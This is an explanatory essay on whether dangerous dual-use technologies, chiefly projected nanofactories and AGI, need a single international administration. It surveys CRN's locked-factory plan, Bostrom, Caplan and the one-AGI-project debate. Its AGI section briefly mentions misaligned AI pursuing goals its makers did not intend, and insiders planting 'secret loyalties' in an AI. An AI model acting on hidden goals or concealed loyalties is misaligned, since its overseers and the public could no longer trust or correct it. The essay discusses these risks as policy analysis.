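# Whether a dangerous general-purpose technology needs a single international administration

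## The question and the technologies it has been asked about

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products by placing molecules under computer control. Nobody has yet made anything useful this way. From 2003, a small American non-profit, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), argued that the technology, if it were developed, might be too dangerous to leave to separate governments and companies, and that the world might need a "single, trustworthy, international administration" to oversee it. In *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance* (2008), CRN's co-founder, Mike Treder, repeated the phrase and asked whether the world had come any closer to such a body.

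If a technology could make everyone richer but could also give anyone a weapon, should one body answerable to many states own, operate or license it worldwide, or is some mixture of national law, company rules and treaties enough? Governments argued over this question for atomic energy in 1946. Scientists and officials have since faced versions of it in biology and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

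### CRN and the nanofactory

Treder and Chris Phoenix founded CRN in December 2002 and ran it as volunteers. In *Revolution in a Box* (2006), an interview with Jamais Cascio, they said that the centre had no paid posts and had recently gathered more than sixty outside experts into a task force. Cascio belonged to the task force, so the interview is friendly.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's press release *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (October 2003) called for an international body, and its case rested largely on timing. Treder conceded that "we don't need it today," but CRN believed that no existing organisation could manage the technology, that a new one might take twenty years to set up, and that the technology could arrive sooner.

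CRN was less settled about what the body would do. In April 2003 it had favoured an "early, closely guarded, international development program", according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), a summary of a CRN report. That would mean building the first machine jointly. The October release referred to overseeing the machine's use. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix wrote only that "some form of international regulation may be required", and Treder allowed in 2008 that an administration might turn out to be unnecessary. A body that builds the first machine needs laboratories and guards, while one that licenses other people's machines needs inspectors and a way to enforce its decisions.

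*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) described a nanofactory, a closed box about the size of a microwave oven. Microscopic fabricators, fixed inside the box and dependent on its power supply, would join molecules into tiny blocks, and later stages would join those blocks into bigger ones until the product was finished. The nanofactory would turn common elements such as carbon into products including diamond structures a hundred times as strong as steel, computers smaller than a bacterium and, on request, another nanofactory.

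The ability to copy itself sets the nanofactory apart from other machine tools. Phoenix and Treder say a tabletop factory could build its duplicate in an hour, a figure they took from *Nanosystems*, a 1992 engineering study by K. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea in the 1980s. If each copy did the same, one factory would become 1,024 in ten hours. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a brief 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, cites a more cautious projection of Drexler's, in which a production system doubles itself in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. At exactly 10,000 seconds per doubling, one factory would become 256 in a day. Even at this slower rate, a government that lost track of a single unrestricted machine could face hundreds a day later, though both calculations assume that feedstock and power never run short.

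### How near the machine is

No nanofactory exists, and specialists have never agreed that one is possible. Between 2001 and 2003 Drexler argued in print with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who held that basic physical principles ruled such machines out. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, was also dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for them in the peer-reviewed literature. The US National Academy of Sciences named no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them to predict how fast, accurate or efficient such a factory could be. GiveWell reviewed these assessments and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. It also suspected that the Royal Society was criticising an older idea, the free-moving "assembler", so the criticism might not apply to a factory with fixed parts.

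Given this, Treder's 2008 claim that the feasibility debate was "largely over" looks premature, as do CRN's more optimistic forecasts. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) summarises Phoenix as writing in August 2003 that there was "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. The ten-year period ended in 2013, and the three decades end in 2033.

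Laboratories have nevertheless made real progress, most visibly at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Two of its researchers, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, have promoted nanofactories for more than twenty years. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes the company's method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures the tiny current between them. CBN inverts this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip above tall molecules that stand on a flat surface. Each molecule acts both as a tip that images the chip and as a tool that reacts with it.

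Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* to place carbon atoms on silicon two at a time, at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C). They first stripped hydrogen from the chosen site to make it reactive. Then they brought chip and molecule together in steps of 50 picometres, taking an image after every step, until the image showed that the carbon had moved across. The transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts. They made an X-shaped pattern of eighteen carbon atoms. They also built chains four atoms long by adding carbon to carbon, and the last and hardest step succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

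In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues describe using a tool molecule to remove silicon atoms from a surface. After they changed one atom in the molecule's core and shortened its legs, it removed silicon in all 163 recorded attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin. They also removed about ten atoms in sequence. All these figures come from the company itself.

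The experiments answer part of the old dispute by showing that mechanical motion can make and break chosen bonds at chosen places. They are still very far from a factory. Phoenix and Treder expected failure rates below one in a quadrillion, but the carbon placements failed about once in fifteen attempts. At that rate, a run of ten would be faultless only about half the time. CRN's product designers were to work with blocks of a billion atoms each. Drexler projected more than a million operations per second from each device, whereas CBN's researchers stop between transfers to take pictures and move to a fresh molecule. The apparatus also does not make its own tools. Chemists synthesise the tool molecules by conventional means and deposit them as a vapour.

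The promised military revolution has not arrived either. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, judged that the idea of a new class of nanotechnology weapons that would alter the balance of power "remains to be realized". CRN's argument is therefore about a machine that nobody has. It may be sound, but evidence on how well any form of control works has to come from technologies that exist.

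### Why neither a ban nor open access is attractive

Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, called molecular manufacturing "general-purpose and dual-use". A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, has a very wide range of uses across the economy. A dual-use technology has both peaceful uses and military or otherwise harmful ones.

Regulation is difficult when a technology is both very dangerous and useful for many purposes. A country that gives up anti-personnel mines loses little else, but a nanofactory that could build missiles could also build water filters, and a government that banned the factory would lose the filters too. Treder listed safe drinking water, cheap clean energy and an end to most poverty among the benefits a ban would forfeit. He also doubted that a ban would hold, since China, Europe and Japan all had their own nanotechnology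 programmes. Leaving everyone free to build would put missiles within reach of every state and many private groups. CRN told Cascio that blanket permission and blanket restriction would both have extremely serious drawbacks, and it sought a middle course in factories that would build only approved designs.

How far this reasoning applies depends on how large the benefits are, and for molecular manufacturing the benefits are as speculative as the weapons. It also depends on how well the label "general-purpose" fits. Computing and AI are fully general-purpose. The claim is newer for biology. The *National Action Plan for U.S. Leadership in Biotechnology* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, refers to biotechnology's "general purpose era" and places it in a contest between democratic and authoritarian states. Nuclear energy is dual-use, but it has comparatively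 few peaceful uses, chiefly electricity, medicine and research. A country that accepts limits on enriching uranium gives up much less than one that accepts limits on computing, which is a reason to be careful when applying nuclear lessons to other technologies.

Externalities help explain why the matter becomes international. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A laboratory that cuts spending on containment keeps the savings, but an outbreak harms everyone the disease reaches. A national government can correct this with fines or licences when the victims are its own citizens. It has much less reason to do so when they live abroad and cannot vote in its elections.

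A security dilemma arises when one state arms to defend itself and another, unsure of its intentions, arms in response. Both may end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight. Treder expected nanofactories to make this worse than it had been with nuclear weapons. If a state could produce an arsenal overnight from an approved design, its neighbours could not know what weapons it would have the following week. He thought this uncertainty might make them cautious but might also tempt them to strike first. An essay by Mark Gubrud in the archives of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, reaches a similar conclusion and extends it to AI. Gubrud argued that nuclear explosives had produced a stalemate, whereas self-copying factories, or arms production fully automated by advanced AI, would push evenly matched rivals to begin a build-up before the other side did. If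 production doubles in hours, a lead of a few days could decide the outcome.

### Four kinds of regime, four technologies

States have proposed or tried four broad kinds of regime for technologies of this sort:

- International ownership or operation, in which a common body runs the dangerous plants itself, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946.
- National programmes under international inspection, in which states keep their own plants and outsiders check them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
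- A ban without inspection, in which states forswear the harmful use and largely trust one another to comply, as under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.
- National and private rules only, which is roughly the position of AI, where governments pass their own laws and developers write their own safety policies.

One technology can fall under more than one of these. For example, international inspectors check that nobody is diverting material from a nuclear power station to weapons, while a national regulator decides whether the reactor is safe to run.

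Which regime can work depends a good deal on physical facts: what the technology consumes, how easily outsiders can see it, and how quickly it can be copied.

| Technology | Materials | Visibility | Speed of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Enriched uranium or plutonium, both scarce and hard to make | Mostly large plants, though states have hidden some | Slow; every bomb needs its own material |
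| Biology | Microbes and ordinary laboratory supplies | Low; a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory | Fast; many microbes multiply within hours |
| Molecular manufacturing (projected) | Common elements, chiefly carbon | Very low; the factory fits on a table | Fast; one to three hours per factory on Drexler's figures |
| AI | Specialised chips and a great deal of electricity | Mixed; large data centres are conspicuous, the work inside them is not | Slow to train a leading model, quick to copy the finished file |

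Treder argued that outsiders can track a nuclear weapons programme more easily than they could a nanotechnology arms programme, because of the scale of research and industry that nuclear weapons require. Nuclear inspectors also have something scarce to count. CRN's nanofactory would give them almost nothing to count, and the April 2003 report summarised by KurzweilAI warned that small factories would be "very easy to smuggle". Biology is uncomfortably close to the nanofactory case. AI is harder to classify. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in buildings that a satellite can photograph, so inspectors might have something to count at that stage, but a thief can carry off the finished model on a hard drive.

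## The argument for one international administration

CRN wanted almost everyone to have a nanofactory, while limiting the knowledge of how to make one to very few people. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder tried to show how this could work. Users would get a sealed machine, and an administration would decide what it could build.

### How the locked factory would work

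Phoenix and Treder separated control of the factory from control of its products. An unrestricted factory is dangerous whatever its owner first makes with it, because it can make more factories. Products range from shoes to missiles, so someone has to judge them individually or by class. An administration that could prevent unauthorised factories could regulate low-risk products, such as shoes, fairly lightly.

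A user would choose a design, and the factory would request it from a central library over a network. The factory would build the design only if the file carried a valid digital signature, which is a number computed from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it, and any change to the file makes it invalid. A user therefore could not alter the approved design for a water pump into a weapon and have the factory build it. A factory that lost contact with the network would disable itself, so a thief would gain little by moving it somewhere remote.

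Waiting for approval of every prototype would slow inventors down. Phoenix and Treder proposed letting them design with ready-made blocks of about a billion atoms each, but not place single molecules. A diamond cube with that many atoms is a little under 200 nanometres wide. Blocks that size are small enough for making a bicycle. But even an ingenious designer could not make a new fabricator from them, because its working parts have to position individual molecules and the blocks are far too coarse for that.

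The blocks would do much less to prevent weapons, because a gun does not need atomic precision and people could presumably design one from blocks. CRN was therefore relying on a physical restriction to stop the spread of factories. Stopping the spread of arms depended on somebody's judgement about which designs to sign, and that judgement calls for an institution.

### Three sets of rules

CRN's call of October 2003 accompanied a paper that Treder presented at a conference in Darmstadt. The paper describes three "systems" for running a society with nanofactories: taking, trading and sharing. A Finnish blog post, *Kolme systeemiä* (2005), quotes the main passages. Soldiers guarding a frontier belong to the taking system and need discipline and secrecy. Shopkeepers trade, and depend on a reputation for honesty. A programmer who adds a feature to free software is sharing, and any number of people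 can benefit because copies cost almost nothing.

Conduct that is right under one system of ethics can be badly wrong under another. *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (Phoenix, 2002) gives the example of offering secrets to a rival, which is probably treason for a soldier but may only be the start of licensing talks for a company. Phoenix took the first two systems from the writer Jane Jacobs and called them Guardian and Commercial.

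He argued that a world with nanofactories would need all three. Someone has to stop people from making weapons, by force if necessary. Companies have to pay for much of the development, but they owe nothing to people who cannot afford their products, and their investors rarely wait more than a few years for a return. Volunteers could design free goods for the poor, but they tend to want everything open, including things that should stay secret.

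Phoenix changed his mind about whether one organisation could do all this. In an early post on a Foresight Institute discussion site, he and Robert Chappell proposed an "interlateral organization" with a branch for each system of ethics. Each branch would decide its own position on a question, then bargain with the other two. The organisation would inspect military programmes, certify products and developers, and settle disputes between commercial, military and humanitarian interests. By December 2002, he was arguing nearly the opposite. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, concluded that a problem needing more than one system of ethics "cannot be solved by a single organization". He thought even separate branches within one organisation would struggle, because leading an army is so different from leading a company.

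That conclusion is in tension with CRN's later reference to a "single" administration. The two are easiest to reconcile if only the security work has to be done by one body. That body could hold the signing keys while companies sold designs and volunteers gave theirs away. Phoenix came close to this view when he compared the nanofactory to the internet, a common infrastructure that governments could regulate, companies could charge tolls on and hobbyists could improve. On this reading, CRN was asking for a world licensing office, a much more modest proposal than a world manufacturer.

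CRN believed that no existing institution was equipped even for that. An arms-control agency has inspectors but no experience of approving cheap medical devices, and a product regulator cannot stop a foreign government from arming itself. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), James Hughes, a public-policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut, surveyed existing institutions. He found that the United Nations' food-standards body, the Codex Alimentarius, issued only voluntary guidelines, and that UN peacekeeping forces were improvised and short of money. KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) quotes CRN's Treder as saying that designing a new institution would be "extremely difficult to accomplish" and that putting the design into effect would be harder still.

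### Harm that crosses borders

The general argument for a single body also applies to technologies other than nanofactories. If one country's failure can harm every other country, each country's safety depends on regimes it does not control, and above all on the worst of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries each run their own regime, and each regime has a 1% chance per year of a failure bad enough to be a disaster for everyone. If the regimes fail independently, the chance that all ten get through a year without such a failure is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904. That leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. A single regime with the same 1% annual risk would take ten years to reach 9.6%, and over those ten years the chance of at least one disaster among the ten regimes would reach 63%.

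Real regimes would not be equally good. The table adds a case in which nine countries are careful and one is careless.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| One regime at 1% | 1.0% |
| Ten regimes at 1% each | 9.6% |
| Nine regimes at 0.1% and one at 5% | 5.9% |
| The same ten, after the nine careful regimes halve their risk | 5.4% |
| The same ten, after the careless regime halves its risk | 3.4% |

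The nine careful countries would gain very little by being more careful themselves. They would gain far more by making the tenth more careful, but they have no authority there. An international administration would give them some authority there. A treaty on minimum standards would too, to a lesser degree, if someone could enforce it.

Copying makes the argument more urgent. If each factory copied itself every hour, as CRN expected, one factory would become about 16.8 million after a day. A regulator who learned of a theft and called a meeting for the next day would be far too late.

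The total for the first day is an upper limit. Phoenix imagined a tabletop factory that weighed two pounds and ran on methanol, so 16.8 million of them would weigh about 15,000 tonnes, and a thief would have trouble buying that much feedstock unnoticed. But the first twelve hours would produce 4,096 factories weighing less than four tonnes in total, which would fit on a lorry. Drexler's slower rate would give the authorities more time, though hardly enough to negotiate a joint response. At either speed, most of the protection has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and Treder (2006) warned that policy made at the last minute might even make the problems worse. This is a strong argument for locks and for rules agreed in advance, but a weaker one for a single body, because several countries could agree on the same lock.

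### Regulation instead of renunciation

Hughes was answering Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy had argued in *Wired* magazine that humanity should give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because the products might copy themselves out of control. He called this "relinquishment". Hughes accepted that the dangers were real but thought a ban would fail. He argued that governments had never managed to prohibit a technology with large peaceful uses, and that a ban would also stop defensive work, since scientists developing vaccines against smallpox or Ebola have to study the viruses. He added that new technology might protect people from natural epidemics and asteroid impacts, so giving it up could be the riskier choice over several decades.

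He was also unimpressed by self-regulation, whether by scientists or by individual states. He thought it could buy time, but that transnational agencies would eventually have to watch, verify and punish, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He endorsed CRN's locked factory and described a similar proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church. Church wanted manufacturers to sell DNA-synthesis machines only to approved laboratories, register them with an international authority and program them not to synthesize dangerous pathogens.

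Hughes makes a better case for the need than for the remedy. He conceded that inspectors can be deceived, and that even inspections "anytime, anywhere" were losing their value as laboratories shrank. He proposed automated global surveillance instead. Parts of it already existed, such as the World Health Organization's network for detecting outbreaks and the groups that track computer viruses, but satellites to detect the heat of runaway nanomachines were only a proposal. He also thought the idea of a "facility" meant nothing in AI research, which is less convincing now that companies train the leading models in data centres visible from orbit. He wanted agencies with real power, but he spoke of them in the plural, proposed to strengthen the existing regimes, and did not argue that one body should run everything.

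Thomas Vandermolen (2006), an intelligence officer in the US Navy, reached a similar position from the standpoint of American security in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*. He rejected leaving the technology to the market, which he called "a strategy of hope", because several successful programmes could lead to an arms race. He rejected a ban because no one could verify it, and because the countries that obeyed would have no defence against one that cheated. He did not favour control by the United States alone either, because an American programme might fall behind rivals that drew on scientists from around the world, and if it won, other countries would resent it.

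Vandermolen therefore wanted the United States to take the lead in founding an international control organisation. It would develop the nanofactory in a closely guarded crash programme and then hand out locked machines, beginning with the poorest regions. Governments that might otherwise start their own programmes would have a reason to cooperate, because they would already be getting the benefits. This is the more ambitious kind of administration, one that builds the machine as well as licensing it, and Vandermolen said it was essential for the organisation to finish before any competitor did.

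Vandermolen also quoted the economist David Friedman, who saw no decent mechanism for central control on the scale required. But Friedman added that markets and property rights work well only when what people do with their property has little effect on others, and that technological progress might end that condition. In that case there might be no workable solution, centralized or decentralized. Vandermolen replied only that someone must find out quickly whether there is one. Friedman's objection applies to every argument in this section, since showing that separate regimes are dangerous does not show that anyone can build a better one.

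### Bostrom's general form

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the argument in general terms. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, nuclear weapons turn out to be simple to make from common materials. An unlocked nanofactory would come close to creating that situation.

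*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post that copies out Bostrom's definitions, gives his hypothesis that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Another summary, *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, gives his threshold for devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

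The default condition has three parts. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. Finally, people's motives vary so widely that someone would use a weapon of mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. If any of these conditions changed enough, a black-ball technology might be survivable.

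Bostrom's division is useful because it separates two tasks that CRN tended to treat as one. If the danger comes from lone attackers, the remedy is very effective policing, which each state could in principle do at home. Global governance is needed to ensure that every state does it, since one that refused would endanger the rest, as the careless regime does in the table. If the danger comes from states themselves, for instance because whoever strikes first would win, domestic police can't help, and only some arrangement above the states can deal with it. Phoenix was thinking mostly of the first danger when he wrote of criminals, terrorists and hobbyists, while Vandermolen worried about both.

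Neither job strictly requires one organisation to own or license the technology. A set of treaties with strong enforcement would count as global governance in Bostrom's sense. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, and thought only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it was false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), responding to an early version of Bostrom's argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable to small groups, and warned of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. If Hanson is right about the trend, people might live with the drawbacks of a powerful administration for a long time before it prevented anything.

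### Testing the premises

CRN's version of the argument works only if nobody breaks the lock on the factories, and Vandermolen expected every hacker in the world to try. He proposed factories that would destroy themselves whenever anyone tampered with them. He accepted that machines would constantly be destroyed this way, but they would be cheap to replace. He also considered making the factories run only on feedstock with a special additive, so that the authorities could cut off the supply. But the feedstock might then become more valuable than oil, and poor countries would lose much of the benefit.

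The difficulty is the number of factories. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million households own one and that each factory has a one-in-a-million chance a year of having its lock completely broken. The chance that this happens to at least one factory is about 63% a year. One may be enough, because it can make others with no lock. To bring the yearly risk down to 1%, each lock would have to be about a hundred times better. Having fewer factories would also reduce the risk. Phoenix mentioned that they might sit in "service bureaus", like print shops, and 10,000 bureaus with the original locks would also give about 1%. People would then have to travel to a factory, which seems a small inconvenience.

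Experience with consumer devices is discouraging. Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, about three years after the discs went on sale. The film studios survived, but a fabricator with a broken lock could be used to build missiles. CRN's layers would help somewhat. Someone who forged a signature on a design made of blocks could make a forbidden product but not a new factory. To do worse, they would need to take control of the fabricators themselves. But the layers share a weakness, because anyone who stole the administration's signing key could approve designs for every factory on Earth, and an ordinary network failure could shut all the factories down. On the evidence available, the assumption that the lock can't be broken is the least plausible part of the plan, at least for machines in private homes.

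The 9.6% figure is also correct only if regimes fail independently, and in practice their failures would be related. If ten countries bought the same lock, they would all be exposed to the same flaw. If that flaw were the only danger, the yearly risk would be 1% however many regimes there were, and merging them would not reduce it. Competition could instead push the risk above 9.6%, because countries racing one another might each cut corners and raise their own risk above 1%. An advantage of having several regimes is that a near miss in one country could teach the others something.

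The case for one body also depends on whether failures can be contained. If a disaster stays within the borders of the regime that caused it, ten separate regimes will have more disasters than a single worldwide one, but smaller ones. The case is strongest where a failure anywhere would affect everyone within days, as CRN expected with self-copying factories, and much weaker for a technology whose accidents stay local.

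The last assumption is that one body would fail no more often than the regimes it replaced. Under the invented figures, a body that took over all ten regimes could have a failure rate of up to 9.6% a year and still do no worse than they did together. That seems a generous margin, but the risk may come more from factories, laboratories and the people who work in them than from the number of governments in charge. An administration that took over every site in ten countries would also take over their careless technicians, and the risk would stay the same unless it improved their work. It might well do so by applying the best country's standards everywhere, but that is a claim about management, which the arithmetic cannot establish.

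The margin disappears if some countries stay out. If the body has a 1% yearly risk and two governments that distrust it run hurried programmes at 5% each, the total yearly risk is about 10.7%, slightly worse than under the original ten regimes. CRN warned that overly tight restrictions would push people to develop the technology independently. A single administration is therefore safer only if nearly everyone joins, and joining has to remain more attractive than leaving.

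CRN became less sure that the world would need a single international administration. In August 2003, according to Kurzweil Library, Phoenix thought the need likely, but by 2008 Treder allowed that it might never arise. He still wanted governments to gain experience of managing global problems together, in case it did. He was encouraged by growing support for the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that other countries may step in when a government fails to protect its own people. He was writing in May 2008, shortly after a cyclone struck Burma, when diplomats were discussing whether to send in aid against the military government's wishes. No country used force to deliver it. An international administration would need much more agreement than there was over Burma to shut down an illegal nanofactory in a country that refused entry.

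## Who would control the administrator, and the argument for several regimes

An administration that could enter a country by force and shut down an illegal nanofactory would be stronger than most governments. CRN's locks would make it stronger still, because everyone else's factories would build only the designs it signed. It would presumably also keep some unrestricted factories, if only to develop better ones, so whoever controlled the administration could build weapons that nobody else could.

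### How it could go wrong

A few staff who handled the signing key could take over the administration without an army, by approving a missile design and keeping the file to themselves. A leading state could take over slowly and legally, by hosting the headquarters, paying most of the budget and picking the senior officials. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Both are centralised and powerful, but they had American backing and "may have simply manifested state power in institutional form".

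Institutions fall into bad hands fairly often, and people usually get them back, but the economist Bryan Caplan argued that they might not be able to under a world government. "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), starts from how the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. The Soviet and Chinese regimes changed because later leaders were no longer willing to accept the consequences of totalitarian rule, not because the regimes were failing. Communist rule had been very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. Caplan thought the later leaders had lost faith largely because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could shut out foreign influence, but it would then stop learning from its neighbours and might become weak enough for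 them to overthrow.

A totalitarian world state would have no neighbours, so nobody could invade it, its officials would see no better example abroad, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan put the chance that such a state will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate is 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and 0.1% if the number does not fall. He admitted that these figures were guesswork. They are consistent with each other as long as he gives a single world state no more than a 20% chance of emerging.

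CRN was asking for much less than a world government, and its plan would leave nearly two hundred countries in place. But Caplan also described how an agency might grow into a government. A world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running a great deal of domestic policy, because environmental rules affect so much of the economy. An office that approved everything a nanofactory could make would affect even more of it. Caplan's argument depends on whether anyone outside the administration could still resist it, and the survival of separate countries would offer little protection if only the administration could make modern weapons.

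Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. He also doubted that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could keep it to itself long enough to dominate the world. If he is right about that, one of the main reasons for an administration is weaker.

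In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), the legal scholar Ilya Somin argued that even without tyranny, people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" (the wording is from the Cato Institute version). At present, an inventor who cannot get a licence in one country can try another. This limits the harm when a regulator wrongly refuses a licence, but it is dangerous because it also lets inventors get around a justified refusal.

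James Hughes answered such worries in a 2008 talk, *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, by saying that anarchy has risks too. Caplan accepted that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil, but he thought few problems had proved as intolerable as they first seemed. So he and Hughes differ mainly over how much to believe predictions of catastrophe.

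A single body could also make ordinary mistakes on a global scale. If it approved a faulty design, every country would have the fault, and if it wrongly refused a medicine, no country would be using it and showing that it worked. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of a central authority over environmental treaties. Such an authority might have noticed the conflict sooner, but it might also have chosen hydrofluorocarbons itself, with no separate climate regime to object.

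The slowness of international negotiations is easier to document. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected negotiations over AI to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do. Licensing individual products should be quicker than writing treaties, but a government could still hold up another country's licences to win concessions in an unrelated dispute.

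The companies that a body regulates may also come to influence it too much, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. A single regulator makes lobbying cheaper because there is only one set of officials to persuade. But only rich companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting of a dozen separate bodies. It is therefore unclear whether one body is more likely to be captured than several, but its capture would do more damage because no other regulator would be left.

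### One AGI project or several

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered whether the companies trying to build it should merge into one project, or whether all but the leader should close. They compared how the options would affect racing, security against theft and the concentration of power. By "Western" they meant mostly American. Their project would be tied to one government, so their conclusions apply only in part to a body answerable to many governments.

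A merger would end most of the racing between American companies. But regulation might restrain that racing anyway, and competition sometimes helps safety, for instance when companies examine each other's systems for faults. The effect on racing with China seems much less clear. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its chips, and that lead would let it slow down when the work became most dangerous. China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan. A government that had set up the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

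A single project would have fewer security systems to defend from thieves and more help from the government, but it would attract more serious attacks. It might also employ more people. Davidson and Hadshar imagined a national project with a thousand staff, any of whom could leak secrets, replacing three companies with a hundred staff each.

They were more confident that a single project would make power easier to abuse. It would have no rivals with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and less reason to sell its best systems. Insiders could more easily give the AI "secret loyalties", meaning hidden biases towards the insiders' interests. A government could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but it could later drop those requirements, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

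Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson judged that centralising was "probably net bad", though they stressed that they were very uncertain. Among the ways they said they could be wrong, the government might be able to protect one project from thieves but not five, or regulation might fail to restrain the companies. They had not modelled how the risks trade off, and they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, at under 10%. Many people in the field put it higher, and would have more reason to favour a single project if they thought that would be safer. Hadshar and Davidson also thought that the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement was larger than the gap between the two arrangements.

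Some readers replied that fewer projects would be safer. One adapted Bostrom's urn, treating each project as another draw and arguing that one misaligned AGI may be enough for catastrophe. In this reader's example, each draw carries a 5% risk, so the total risk from five independent projects would be about 23%. The reader made a similar point about theft. A thief might have a 50% chance of robbing a single well-defended project, but a 70% chance of robbing at least one of three projects if the chance at each is 33%. The figures are invented, and the calculations, like the one for ten national regimes, assume that failures are independent.

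The authors answered, in part, that more projects also mean more attempts to find a safe method. A single responsible company could change everyone's behaviour by publishing such a method, or by proving that the usual methods are dangerous. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, which seems a fair doubt.

Other readers thought a merger would slow the work down, and saw this as a good thing. One cited nuclear fusion, where supporters of a single reactor design, the tokamak, had won most of the public money for about half a century, leaving little for alternatives. Another reader attributed fusion's slow progress to poor materials instead. If the first reader is right, one mistaken decision held back the whole field, which is bad for a source of clean energy but might be welcome for a weapon. Readers also pointed out that one project is easier to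 stop than many, and the authors agreed.

A later commenter, apparently Davidson, was more worried about racing than before and concluded that two projects were probably better than either one or six. Commenters also touched on a joint American and Chinese project, which is closer to what CRN wanted. One thought the argument for it was probably stronger than the one for an American merger, because nobody can regulate both countries the way Washington can regulate its own companies. Another thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree.

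### What several regimes might do better

The political economist Elinor Ostrom developed the idea of polycentric governance, in which many authorities, from town councils to international bodies, make rules fairly independently within their own, often overlapping, domains. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom (2009) argued that smaller authorities could try different policies and compare the results, as long as they shared information and monitored one another. She did not think that policies adopted only at the global level would win enough trust from citizens and firms. She also considered relying on one governmental unit a weak approach because of free riders, who enjoy the benefits of an agreement and leave the costs to others.

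Ostrom's argument for several regimes suits climate change unusually well. Emission cuts add up, so a successful policy in one city helps everyone a little even if the next city does nothing. Protection against a self-copying weapon doesn't add up in this way, because it depends on the most careless country. Learning by experiment also requires that people survive the failed experiments. The argument is therefore much stronger for regulating the ordinary products of a nanofactory than for controlling the factories themselves.

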